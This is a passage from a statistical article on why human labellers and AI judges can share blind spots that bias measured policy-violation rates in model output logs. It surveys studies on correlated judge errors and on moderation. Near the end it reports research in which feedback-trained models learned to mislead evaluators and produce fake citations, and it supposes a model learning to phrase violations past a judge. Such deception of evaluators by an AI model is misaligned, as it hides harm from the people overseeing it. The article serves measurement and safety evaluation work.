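bias for the true rate = (labellers' false alarms − labellers' misses) / N

with both counts taken over the whole log. The judge does not appear in this formula, so a better judge can reduce the sampling error but not this bias. The same holds for GREG, apart from its own very small bias. Choi and colleagues derive an equivalent expression in terms of the labellers' recall and false-positive rate.

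In the log with a human-label rate of 1%, labellers would mark 10,000 of the million outputs as violations, and the judge flags 8,000 of those and 19,800 others. Suppose the labellers raise no false alarms, but the log also contains 4,000 violations that none of them recognises, such as instructions for making a toxic gas in shorthand that only a chemist would understand. The true rate is then 1.4%, but the estimate still averages 1.0%.

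These labellers label 99.6% of outputs correctly, but violations are so rare that errors on the other 0.4% amount to 29% of the violations. The true rate is 40% higher than the average estimate. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns that ignoring labelling errors can bias an analysis even when the labels are more than 90% accurate.

False alarms and misses can offset each other. If the labellers also marked 4,000 harmless outputs as harmful, the estimate would average the correct 1.4%, but only by luck. If the number of false alarms or misses then changed, the average would no longer be correct.

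Collecting more labels narrows the interval around the wrong value.

| Labels | Typical 95% interval | Intervals that contain the true 1.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.5% | about two thirds |
| 2,000 | 0.6% to 1.4% | just under half |
| 5,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% | about 10% |
| 20,000 | 0.9% to 1.1% | almost none |

The bias is about 2 standard errors with 2,000 labels and 6.5 with 20,000. The extra 18,000 labels reduce the root-mean-square error only from 0.45 to 0.40 percentage points, because almost all of the remaining error is bias.

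Survey statisticians call a similar pattern the Big Data Paradox, a name taken from a 2018 paper by Meng. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) shows that bias from who responds, measured in standard errors, can grow with the square root of the sample size. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) gives a real example. The smallest of three surveys had intervals that contained the official vaccination rate 10 times out of 11, while a far larger survey run through Facebook had very narrow intervals that had almost no chance of containing it. The bias there came from who responded and here it comes from labellers' mistakes, but the effect on the interval is the same.

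### Four kinds of violation

Suppose the judge flags 1,000 of the 4,000 violations that the labellers miss. Those 1,000 are among the 19,800 flags that the labellers would call false alarms. The log's 14,000 violations then fall into four groups. The residuals below come from the difference estimator.

| Who recognises the violation | Violations | Label | Judge's flag | Residual | Effect on the estimate |
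|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 8,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Counted |
| Only the labellers | 2,000 | 1 | 0 | +1 | Counted, because the correction adds them |
| Only the judge | 1,000 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Missing, because the correction removes them |
| Neither | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Missing |

The correction makes up for violations that only the judge misses, but it makes the estimate worse when only the judge is right. The judge rate included those 1,000 violations, and the residuals subtract them. The developer can see these disagreements, however, because a random sample of 2,000 contains about 40 outputs that the judge flagged and the labellers passed. About two of them are real violations, and a chemist could read all 40 in an hour.

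The same sample contains about six violations that neither the judge nor the labellers recognise, among roughly 1,940 outputs that both consider harmless. Nothing in the data distinguishes those six from the rest. A second log could have the same labels and scores even if these 3,000 outputs really were harmless. Its true rate would be 1.1% instead of 1.4%, but every possible sample would give the same estimate for both logs. Choi and colleagues conclude more generally that if nobody knows how reliable the labellers are, one label per output cannot determine the true rate without further assumptions. Outputs outside the sampling frame cause a similar problem, but there the developer may know what kind of traffic is missing.

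Shared errors also distort the judge's measured performance. Its recall is 80% when measured against the labels, but it actually catches 9,000 of 14,000 violations, or 64%. Choi and colleagues point out that error rates measured against imperfect labels describe agreement with the labellers, not accuracy. The Rogan-Gladen correction therefore does not avoid the problem, and it also gives 1.0% when it uses error rates measured against these labels.

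Choi and colleagues show how to recover the judge's error rates if the developer somehow knows the labellers' true error rates. Their method assumes that the judge is no more likely to miss a real violation that the labellers miss than one they catch. If that were true in this log, the judge and the labellers would both miss about 1,430 violations. They both miss 3,000, so the method would give wrong error rates for the judge.

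### Why the same bias is harder to notice

The bias comes entirely from the labellers, so it is no larger when the judge shares their blind spot, but it is harder to notice. For example, suppose two judges, A and B, review the same log. Each catches 9,000 of the 10,000 violations that the labellers recognise and flags 1,000 harmless outputs. Judge A also catches all 4,000 violations that the labellers miss, while judge B catches none.

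| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| True recall | 93% | 64% |
| Judge rate | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Average GREG estimate | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Flags that labellers confirm | 64% | 90% |
| Agreement with labellers | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Standard error with 2,000 labels (points) | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| What 2,000 labels are worth | 4,700 | 10,400 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what two raters would reach by chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Like every other measure in the table that relies on the labels, it gives the worse judge the better score. Judge A's rate happens to be right, but the correction turns it into a wrong estimate.

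The standard errors differ because they depend on disagreement between judge and labellers, not on mistakes. Judge A's 4,000 correct flags all count as disagreements. Judge B agrees with the labellers on those outputs, so its residuals there are close to zero and its interval is narrower, at about 0.8% to 1.2%, compared with 0.7% to 1.3% for Judge A. Neither typical interval includes 1.4%.

This effect is large only when the judge raises few false alarms. If the noisier judge in the original example missed all 4,000 of these violations instead of catching them, GREG's standard error would shrink by only about 2%, because false alarms account for most of the judge's disagreement with the labellers.

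A developer who picks the judge that agrees best with the labellers would choose judge B. Fine-tuning a judge on the labels could create the same problem, because the training data would include every violation that the labellers marked as harmless. A judge that greatly reduces the number of labels needed may therefore be accurate, or it may make the same mistakes as the labellers.

Having several people read each output does not always help. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a quality-control method that treats reviews as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label if the reviewers share a bias. In the paper's example, reviewers compare two answers and keep approving the longer one, even though it is worse.

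Suppose one in ten outputs on some topic violates the policy, and a reviewer normally passes 20% of violations and 98% of harmless outputs. If three reviewers pass an output and their errors are independent, the chance that it is a violation falls from 10% to about 0.1%. But if all three always miss the kind of violation that occurs on this topic, the chance stays near 10%. Panels of language models can have the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that one nine-judge panel is worth about two independent votes.

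In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) simulated how shared blind spots affect estimated rates. They generated sets of 50,000 items with a true rate of about 43%, in which some items were hard for both human coders and the automated classifier. Coders labelled a tenth of the items. One method used only a single coder's labels, and the other used the combined labels of two coders to correct the classifier's scores.

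| Scenario | 95% intervals containing the true rate: one coder, no classifier | Two coders and classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 82% |
| Realistic | 69% | 57% |
| Hard | 54% | 43% |

The second method did worse even though it used more information. In the realistic scenario, its intervals averaged 2.7 percentage points wide instead of 3.5, but they did not account for the coders' errors. The average bias was only about 0.1 points, so the coders probably pushed the estimate up in some simulated runs and down in others. A developer has only one set of labellers, so their errors do not average out in this way.

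### Fewer labels where they are needed

Sampling by the judge's score makes a shared blind spot even harder to find. A simple random sample of 2,000 outputs would contain about eight of the 4,000 violations that the labellers miss. A sample of 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged outputs would contain fewer, because the judge misses these violations too and only half the sample comes from outputs it didn't flag.

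With judge A, the sample would contain about 286 of these violations. The labellers would still pass all of them, so the estimate would be no better. But these violations would make up four fifths of the judge's apparent false alarms, and a chemist who read ten of those alarms would almost certainly notice the problem. With judge B, the sample would contain only about four such violations, all among the unflagged outputs.

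The sampling weights do not compensate for this. Each of the four missed outputs represents about 990 outputs in the log, but the labellers marked it as harmless, so it adds nothing to the estimate. If someone recognised one of them as harmful, the estimate would rise by 0.1 percentage points. The developer would then know that the blind spot exists but have only a rough idea of its size.

Active sampling has the same weakness if it selects outputs on which the judge is uncertain. A judge that fails to detect a kind of violation may classify the output as harmless with high confidence.

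### A new model that seems to improve

A blind spot can bias comparisons between models as well as rates. Suppose a new model also produces 14,000 violations per million outputs, but the labellers and the judge both miss 8,000 of them. The true rate is still 1.4%, while the estimate falls from 1.0% to 0.6%.

With judge B and 2,000 labels for each model, a typical 95% interval for the fall would run from about 0.15 to 0.65 percentage points, so the developer would probably report a statistically significant improvement. The judge rate would also fall, from 1.0% to 0.64%, which would look like confirmation even though both figures fell for the same reason.

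Correcting each model's estimate with its own labels, as Mozer recommends, does not remove differences in the labellers' errors. If B_old and B_new are the labellers' biases on the two models, then on average

estimated change = true change + (B_new − B_old)

In this example the true change is zero, B_old is −0.4 points and B_new is −0.8.

A comparison between two models can still be accurate when the estimated rate for each is wrong. If the labellers miss 4,000 violations from each model, the two biases cancel in the difference between the rates. If they miss the same share of each model's violations, the difference in percentage points is too small, but the percentage change is correct. For example, a fall in the true rate from 1.4% to 0.7% would appear as a fall from 1.0% to 0.5%, and the developer would correctly report that the rate had halved.

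But safety work can change which violations remain. Suppose the developer uses judge B as a filter that replaces every flagged reply with a refusal. The filter removes 9,000 of the violations that labellers recognise and none of the 4,000 that labellers miss.

| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Human-label rate | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Share of violations in the blind spot | 29% | 80% |

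The filter removes 64% of violations, but the estimate shows a 90% reduction. Training a model to avoid outputs that the judge flags could have a similar effect. It could even increase the number of unrecognised violations if the model learned to phrase them in ways that the judge misses.

Chew and Williams found that labelling errors can harm comparisons much more than overall rates. In their simulations, the methods that relied on uncorrected coder labels underestimated the effect of one variable on the outcome by 41% to 85%, and none of their 95% intervals contained the true value.

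The same pattern appeared in about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which crowdworkers had labelled for personal attacks. A separate panel of crowdworkers supplied the reference labels. After adjustment for other variables, the odds that a comment by a logged-in editor was an attack were about 24% of the odds for other editors. The method that treated the combined labels of two audit panels as correct gave about 34%, so it made the groups look more alike than they were.

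Safety teams may also be less likely to question a fall in the measured rate than a rise. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues treat unexpected rises as suspect, because labelling errors mostly push the measured rate up when violations are rare. The expert review that follows can find false alarms but not blind spots, because it covers only outputs already marked as violating. Pinterest's random human checks could reveal a blind spot if the reviewers recognise what the language model missed.

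The opposite error, an apparent rise, occurs when labellers learn to recognise a violation they used to miss, as may have happened on Instagram.

### Random slips and disagreements about the policy

Not every wrong or disputed label comes from a blind spot. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate four reasons why labels vary:

- some items are hard for everyone
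- some labellers are consistently stricter or less expert than others
- labellers make momentary slips, for example when tired
- labellers interpret the task differently, and more than one interpretation is defensible

A blind spot is an extreme case of the first, in which everyone makes the same mistake, and it needs a different response from slips and differences of interpretation. The next table shows what happens to the human-label rate in the million-output log when a majority vote of three labellers replaces a single labeller. Each row has only one kind of problem.

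| Problem | One labeller | Majority of three | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each labeller gets a random 1% of outputs wrong | 2.37% | 1.43% | 1.40% |
| No labeller recognises 4,000 of the violations | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.40% |
| 40% of labellers consider 4,000 outputs violations and 60% do not | 1.16% | 1.14% | 1.00% or 1.40%, depending on the policy |

Labellers' random slips inflate the violation count because there are about 70 harmless outputs for every violation. One labeller would miss 140 violations but wrongly mark 9,860 harmless outputs as violations. A majority vote removes nearly all of these errors, since two people rarely slip on the same output, but it does not correct errors caused by a shared blind spot.

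In the third row, extra votes move the rate towards 1.00%, which is what a very large panel would give by following the majority's reading of the policy. That rate is right only if the majority reads the policy as the developer intended. If the policy is unclear, the developer has to decide what it means, because more labels can't settle that.

The three problems also look different in the data. A labeller who made a careless mistake will often give a different answer on a second reading. Labellers who interpret the policy differently each tend to repeat their own answer. Labellers who share a blind spot give the same answer as one another and repeat it on a second reading, just as they would if they were right.

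Chew and colleagues show how much the results depend on what counts as an error. They analysed 500 sentence pairs for which four annotators had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed all the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them.

When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus as an error, error rates varied mainly between items, with a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale, against 0.30 between annotators. When they counted only labels that an annotator later rejected as their own mistakes, almost all the variation was between annotators, at 1.19 against 0.05 between items. Neither definition can reveal a shared blind spot, because if all four annotators misread an item in the same way and stand by their answers, the item has no errors under either.

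Expert review can find a blind spot only if the experts do not share it. Chew and Williams define the correct label as the one a chosen review procedure would give, and warn that their method inherits any bias in the experts' decisions. If neither the labellers nor the senior reviewers know any chemistry, a senior reviewer would also label the shorthand instructions "harmless".

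## How often do people and AI judges miss the same things?

AI judges often make the same mistakes as one another, but there is little evidence on how often people share those mistakes. Most studies score judges against human labels, so they count a judge as correct when it misses a violation that the labellers also missed. The closest measurements come from social media moderation, and none covers a log of model outputs. In one set of posts, language models missed 12–16% of the violations that the platform's own moderation had missed.

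### AI judges repeat one another's mistakes

For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, published in May 2026, nine language models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences. They had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. Each model got roughly 30% of the pairs wrong, and the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. By the formula given earlier for several outputs from one user, nine judges are then worth

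9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. With that correlation, even an enormous panel would be worth only about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one pair. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Using models from different developers helped only a little. Their average correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.44 for models from the same developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a larger difference and finds that more accurate models make more similar errors. Replacing two mediocre judges with two good ones may therefore reduce the number of errors but increase the overlap among those that remain.

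Asking the same judge again adds even less information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2026) had seven open-weight models each decide ten times whether an answer matched a reference. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

Automated judges with different designs can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing any reasoning, on 5,003 judgements from seven public benchmarks. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50% expected if their errors had been independent. Part of this overlap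 may come from a stricter standard rather than from missing something, because Jev and the language models all scored the work lower than people did on six of the seven panels with graded ratings.

AI judges can agree well with people and still share errors with each other. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two AI judges graded answers to riddles from many cultures. Each agreed with the human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another (Cohen's kappa of about 0.8). But the judges shared around two thirds of their errors, and they were lenient towards the strongest models. Both accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected, and 6.9% of the rejected GPT-5.5 answers.

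Models also differ greatly in how much harmful content they miss. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B missed 8% of harmful content and wrongly flagged 85% of harmless content, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% and wrongly flagged 10%. The share of harmful content that both models missed can therefore be at most 8%, however similar their errors are.

These findings matter to a developer considering a panel of judges, but they are only indirect evidence about people. Nearly every error in these studies is a disagreement with human labels, so mistakes that people share do not show up.

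The same problem affects the comparison with people in *Nine Judges*. The paper estimates that ten human labels are worth about four to six independent ones, so people seem to make more varied mistakes than models. But the answer key is the majority view of those same people. If most of them made the same mistake, it counts as the right answer, and a model that avoided it is marked wrong.

### People and models on the same items

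Yang and colleagues' JABER paper, discussed earlier for its proof about reviewers with a shared bias, also examines existing judgements from several public datasets. In most of these datasets, all the judges are language models, and people only supply the answer key.

A program, not a person, labels one dataset by checking whether each reply followed its instructions. When an initial judge made an error on this dataset, models from the same family were 18 percentage points more likely to repeat it than models from other families. No human reviewers took part, so this result again concerns only AI judges.

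Another dataset does compare people with models, on 150 science and engineering questions. Yang and colleagues used the 76 records where two experts agreed and a third had given a rating. The third expert gave the same answer as the first two on 75 of them, and was 11 to 25 percentage points more accurate than the six language-model judges. This suggests that experts can catch much of what model judges get wrong. But dropping the records where the first two experts disagreed probably removed many of the hardest cases, and a mistake all three experts made would count as correct.

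Researchers who check human labels for errors usually look only at disagreements. For *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025), reviewers reread 46 records on which the best models had disagreed with the annotators. Many of the models' supposed errors were actually the annotators' errors. In a few cases both were wrong, which could happen because the task had more than two possible answers. In a yes/no task such as policy labelling, one side of every disagreement must be right, so the judge and labeller can share an error only where they agree. The paper acknowledges that nobody had checked the records on which the models and annotators agreed.

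People and models can also notice different things. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), both marked problem passages in texts, such as factual errors and propaganda. Researchers reviewed the models' annotations on 216 samples, and the annotations they considered correct had only a 24% overlap with the human ones, or 51% on a more forgiving measure. Some of the gap comes from disagreement about where a passage begins and ends. Still, the models seem to have found real problems that people overlooked, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use one to check the other. This result does not show how many problems both overlooked.

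### Moderators and language models

Content moderation is closer to the work of a safety team, because moderators apply a written policy to large amounts of mostly harmless material. When a study reports the miss rates of both people and a model, we can calculate limits on the share of violations that both missed. If people miss a share a of the violations and the model misses a share b, the share missed by both is at least a + b − 1 and at most the smaller of a and b.

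*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi et al., 2025) compared how well professional reviewers and six models found content that advertisers want to avoid, such as drugs or violence, in 1,500 videos. A senior reviewer checked a sample of the human decisions and found that reviewers had caught 97% of the risky videos. The models caught 83–98%. In one case, a reviewer passed a video about a fictional serial killer that all six models flagged, and the senior reviewer agreed with the models.

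In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) studied moderation on the social network Bluesky. Two of them labelled 4,000 posts under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, 2.7% broke the policy. Bluesky's combination of automated tools and human moderators had caught 12% of these, and four language models caught 58–67%.

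They also selected 1,000 posts that Bluesky had left unlabelled but that closely resembled posts it had labelled. Of these, 34.6% broke the policy. Each model caught 84–88% of the violations, so both Bluesky and the model missed the remaining 12–16%.

The table gives the possible range of shared misses for some of the models in the two studies.

| Material | People or platform missed | Model missed | Both missed |
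|---|---|---|---|
| Random Bluesky posts | 88% | Gemini 3.5: 33% | 21–33% |
| Random Bluesky posts | 88% | GPT-5.6: 42% | 30–42% |
| Unlabelled posts resembling labelled ones | 100% | Gemini 3.5: 13% | 13% |
| Videos | 3% | GPT-4o: 17% | 0–3% |
| Videos | 3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 2% | 0–2% |

The ranges differ so much partly because the human review differed. Levi's reviewers watched each video, or at least its first minute. Bluesky had more than a billion posts to moderate in ten months, and its moderators may never have seen many of the violating ones. Its 88% miss rate is therefore weak evidence of how often a person overlooks a violation while reading it.

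The figures for random posts also don't show whether the errors are correlated. If Bluesky and Gemini 3.5 had missed violations independently, they would both have missed the same 29% of violations, which is well inside the possible range. The sample contains only about 27 violations, so one post changes a miss rate by almost four percentage points.

The posts chosen for their resemblance to labelled ones give a more precise figure, but they probably understate the problem because they look like violations that Bluesky already catches. A blind spot is more likely to involve something unfamiliar. Every row about Bluesky uses the authors' own labels as the correct answers, so it omits any violation the authors failed to recognise.

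*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a second study of Bluesky, compared seven models with Bluesky's moderators and two of the paper's authors. For rudeness, any two of the three human judgements matched on 83–92% of posts, and the models agreed with Bluesky's decisions on 84–91%. To calculate how much the models caught, the study kept only posts on which all three human judgements matched, and the models caught 95–98% of the posts judged rude. This design is sensible, but it cannot show how often people and models miss the same rude posts, because a rude post that all three people passed would have counted as harmless.

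The only check on conversations with chatbots is very small. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used automated detectors to find users who insulted or coerced a chatbot. A check of conversations the detectors had not flagged found mistreatment in four, or 13.8%, with a 95% interval of 5.5% to 30.6%. The sample was not a simple random one, so this wide interval is approximate. The study also measured the behaviour of users rather than of the model.

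None of these studies counts the policy violations that labellers and a judge both miss in a real deployment log. They are evidence that such misses occur and can make up a noticeable share of violations. A developer cannot add their figures to its own estimate, because the overlap depends on the policy, the reviewers and the model, and all three would be different in its deployment.

### Labellers who see the judge's verdict

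Some shared errors arise because the labellers don't work independently of the judge. A team may show them the judge's verdict to save time, and people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this in a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowdworkers.

The main task was to label 200 excerpts from community conversations about COVID-19 with 20 possible themes, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people read each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

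Without suggestions, a majority of annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. When the interface suggested GPT-4's labels, this rose to 81–87%, whether or not the interface said they came from an AI. The annotators became more confident but not faster.

The suggestions also changed how common the themes appeared to be. Annotators found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 excerpts without suggestions and in 19 with them, so its measured prevalence rose from 2% to 9.5%.

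GPT-4 appeared much more accurate when scored against labels it had influenced, with an average F1 score of 0.79, compared with 0.47 against the unaided labels. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79. If labellers copy the judge's verdicts in a GREG estimate, the judge's errors do not show up in the residuals.

The experiment is limited evidence about missed violations. The overlap figures show that people accepted labels they would not otherwise have chosen, but a shared blind spot requires the opposite effect, where people leave out a label because the model did not suggest it. The themes were also open to interpretation, so the annotators may sometimes have been right to change their minds. Policy experts might also be harder to sway than crowdworkers. Even so, the effect is large, and a team can easily avoid it by hiding the judge's verdict until the labeller has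 recorded an answer.

### Shared guidelines and judges chosen for agreement

Labellers and the judge are not fully independent if both work from the same written policy, even when the labellers can't see the judge's verdict. Chou and colleagues, for instance, gave people and models the same short definition of rudeness. If a policy omits some kind of harm, a careful labeller and a careful judge may both miss it as a result.

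Majumdar and colleagues found that adding detailed policy rules to the prompt roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and brought some models closer to the human rate. They also asked two models to cite the rules behind their decisions on posts that Bluesky had labelled. About 40% of the policy's 177 rules were never cited by either model. Some of those rules may not have applied to the posts, but both models may tend to overlook others. The study did not vary the guidelines that people received, so it cannot show how much a common policy contributes to errors that people and models share.

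Developers can increase the overlap further by choosing judges that agree with labellers. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of whether a language model can replace a human annotator. The test takes several human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks that agreement within the group does not fall by more than a small margin. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, 71 of 201 combinations passed. When each model used the best of five prompting techniques for it, 95 passed.

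The test suits tasks where human judgement defines the right answer, as Omar and colleagues intend. It is less suitable when the labellers share a blind spot, because it then favours a judge with the same blind spot, like judge B in the earlier example.

It is unclear how much this selection matters in practice. In *CulturalRiddles*, adding ten examples to the judges' prompts changed their agreement with people by only about 0.01, so a few examples do not always make a judge agree much more with its labellers. Fine-tuning on thousands of labels could have a larger effect.

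### Outputs that are hard to check

Labellers and judges can also miss the same violation because the output hides it. By 2024, researchers had found that human reviewers miss flaws in code written by language models. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) recounts that Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained on human feedback can learn to mislead evaluators without anyone training them to.

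Later work similarly found that higher ratings can accompany more misleading text. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after training on feedback. After training, more than 80% of its replies received the top rating from evaluators, an increase of 48%. In one benchmark, the training also increased all four kinds of misleading language studied, including unverified claims and true statements that create a false impression. The study did not measure whether the same replies misled both people and AI judges.

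Invented citations are a simple example of an error that both a human labeller and an AI judge could miss. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* points out that only checking reveals whether an answer that looks sourced really is, and that the pipelines that collect ratings skip this expensive step. A labeller and a judge who both read only the reply would lack the same information, however differently they reasoned. Giving one of them time or tools to look up the source would reduce the overlap in their errors more than adding another reader who sees only the reply.

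## Can a shared blind spot be detected or bounded?

Human labels and judge scores cannot reveal a violation that both the labellers and the judge miss, however many of them the developer collects. Detecting one requires evidence from a different source, such as a specialist who rereads a random part of the labelled sample. Without such evidence, the developer can still report a range for the true rate, but must assume a minimum for the labellers' recall to calculate it.

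### More unknowns than data

The million-output log contains 4,000 violations that no labeller recognises. If labellers read every output, their labels and the judge's flags would sort the outputs into four groups.

| | Labellers mark | Labellers pass |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 0.80% | 1.98% |
| Judge passes | 0.20% | 97.02% |

The four shares add up to 100%, so only three of them are free to vary. Explaining them takes at least five unknowns: the true rate T, the judge's recall r_J and false-positive rate f_J, and the labellers' recall r_L and false-positive rate f_L. If the judge and the labellers make their errors independently of each other, then

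share that both mark = T × r_J × r_L + (1 − T) × f_J × f_L

and the other three shares have similar formulas. Three free numbers cannot determine five unknowns.

Dependent errors add two more unknowns, one for violating outputs and one for harmless ones. *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests*, which evaluates COVID-19 tests, writes them as extra terms in the same formula:

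share that both mark = T × (r_J × r_L + c₁) + (1 − T) × (f_J × f_L + c₀)

In this log, the judge catches 64% of the violations and the labellers catch 71%. If their errors were independent, both would catch the same 46% of violations, but they both catch the same 57%, so c₁ is 0.11.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that without limits on the judges' errors, any true rate from 0% to 100% fits the observed verdicts, however many judges are added. This is because the verdicts could follow the same pattern on violating outputs as on harmless ones, in which case the combined pattern would be the same at every rate. Assuming that violating outputs get at least as many flags as harmless ones does not help, because the two could still get equally many.

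Their data also show that real judges' errors are far from independent. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 each classified the same 1,000 replies, of which experts considered 65% toxic. All three models missed the same 14.2% of the toxic replies. If their errors had been independent, the overlap expected from each model's recall would have been only 4.5%.

### Latent class models

A latent class model treats the true label as hidden and estimates it together with the raters' error rates, usually by assuming that errors are independent. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to do this with only two tests by applying them to two populations with different disease rates and assuming that each test's error rates are the same in both populations. Each population gives three free proportions, for a total of six, which matches the number of unknowns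 (two disease rates and four error rates).

The equations have two solutions, and the second swaps the healthy and sick groups. To choose between the solutions, the researcher has to assume that the tests do better than chance.

Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. The sanatorium study also included 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, and among them the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The close match suggests the method worked well, but the two sets of estimates are not independent because both use data from the sanatorium study.

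This success is less reassuring for a safety team. Hui and Walter consider independent errors reasonable when tests have "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, but a labeller and a language model read the same text. The tuberculosis researchers could also check their answer against the cultures, and a safety team often has no similar check.

Suppose the log comes from two products of equal size, with true rates of 0.4% and 2.4%. The judge and the labellers have the same error rates on both, and the same shared blind spot. Even with unlimited data, the Hui-Walter method would give the wrong answers below.

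| | True value | Hui-Walter estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate, first product | 0.4% | 0.32% |
| Violation rate, second product | 2.4% | 1.92% |
| Labellers' recall | 71% | 89% |
| Judge's recall | 64% | 80% |
| Violations in the log that both miss | 3,000 | 240 |

The judge flags 80% of the violations that labellers recognise. Under the independence assumption, it also flags 80% of those they miss, which implies that both miss very few. The estimated rate for the whole log is therefore 1.12%, closer to the human-label rate of 1.0% than to the true rate of 1.4%. With judge B from the earlier example, which misses all 4,000 violations that labellers don't recognise, the estimate would be about 1.0%. The model fits the data in the table's example perfectly, so a test of fit would not detect the error.

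A third product would not determine the two dependence terms either, even though three products give nine proportions and the model with dependence has nine unknowns. If the error patterns are the same for every product, each product's four shares are a mixture of the same two patterns, one for violating outputs and one for harmless ones. A third product therefore adds only one new number, and its own violation rate is a new unknown.

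Tests on machine classifiers have had mixed results. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applied the method to two models that predicted whether people earned over $50,000, using men and women as the two populations. The 95% interval for the share of men who were high earners contained the true value, but the interval for women missed the true value by 0.7 percentage points. All four intervals for the models' error rates also missed the true values.

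Zhang and Martinez fitted a latent class model to their repeated verdicts from single judges. In all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and test set, the model underestimated the sum of the judge's two error rates, by a median of 31 percentage points. In simulations with strongly correlated verdicts, the bias was almost the same with twenty verdicts per item as with three. Adding a parameter for the correlation brought coverage to about 90% on the balanced test set, but made the intervals for one error rate about twelve times as wide.

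That repair works because ten verdicts from one judge give some information about how the verdicts vary together. With one judge verdict and one human label per output, the developer has to choose a form for the dependence between them, and *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) points out that several forms may fit the same data.

### Known error rates and repeated reviews

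If the developer knows the labellers' error rates, the true rate is easy to recover. Choi and colleagues give the formula in an appendix to their October 2026 paper:

T = (H − f_L) / (r_L − f_L)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction applied to the human labellers. The formula does not include the judge, so it makes no difference here whether the judge shares the labellers' errors. Choi and colleagues need independence only for the further step of recovering the judge's own error rates.

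In the example log, recall is 10/14 and there are no false alarms, so dividing the measured rate of 1.0% by 0.714 gives the correct rate of 1.4%. But recall is hard to measure. If the developer tests labellers on familiar violations and they catch 95%, the same formula gives only 1.05%.

Errors in the measured recall also limit how precise the corrected rate can be. Suppose specialists have found 28 violations to test the labellers on. Even if the developer knew H exactly, the standard error of the corrected rate would be about 0.17 percentage points, and labelling more of the log would not reduce it.

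Asking more reviewers the same question may not help at all. Yang and colleagues model a reviewer who checks whether an existing label is right. Without a bias, the log-odds that the reviewer approves are w for a correct label and −w for an incorrect one. A shared bias in favour of the label adds d to the log-odds. If d equals 2w, the log-odds for an incorrect label become −w + 2w = w, so reviewers are as likely to approve it as they would be to approve a correct label without the bias.

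Approvals then give no evidence for one of these two explanations over the other, so their relative probability never changes. For example, suppose a "harmless" label starts with a 90% chance of being correct, and there is a 50% chance that reviewers share a bias towards it. If the label is wrong and the bias is real, the calculated chance that the label is correct still ends up at 90% after a very large number of reviews.

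An exact match between d and 2w would be a coincidence, but a near match is almost as bad. The information from each review grows with the square of the mismatch, so a mismatch one tenth as large requires about a hundred times as many reviews.

Yang and colleagues also prove that a different kind of check can separate the two explanations, provided the bias's effect relative to accuracy differs between the old check and the new one. In their model, the new check asks for a new label instead of approval of the old one. A safety team might instead let the reviewer run the code or look up the chemical. The theory concerns single labels and assumes the strength of the bias is known, so it does not estimate a violation rate. It does give a good reason to spend money on a different kind of review instead of a fourth or fifth vote.

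### A stronger review of a random subsample

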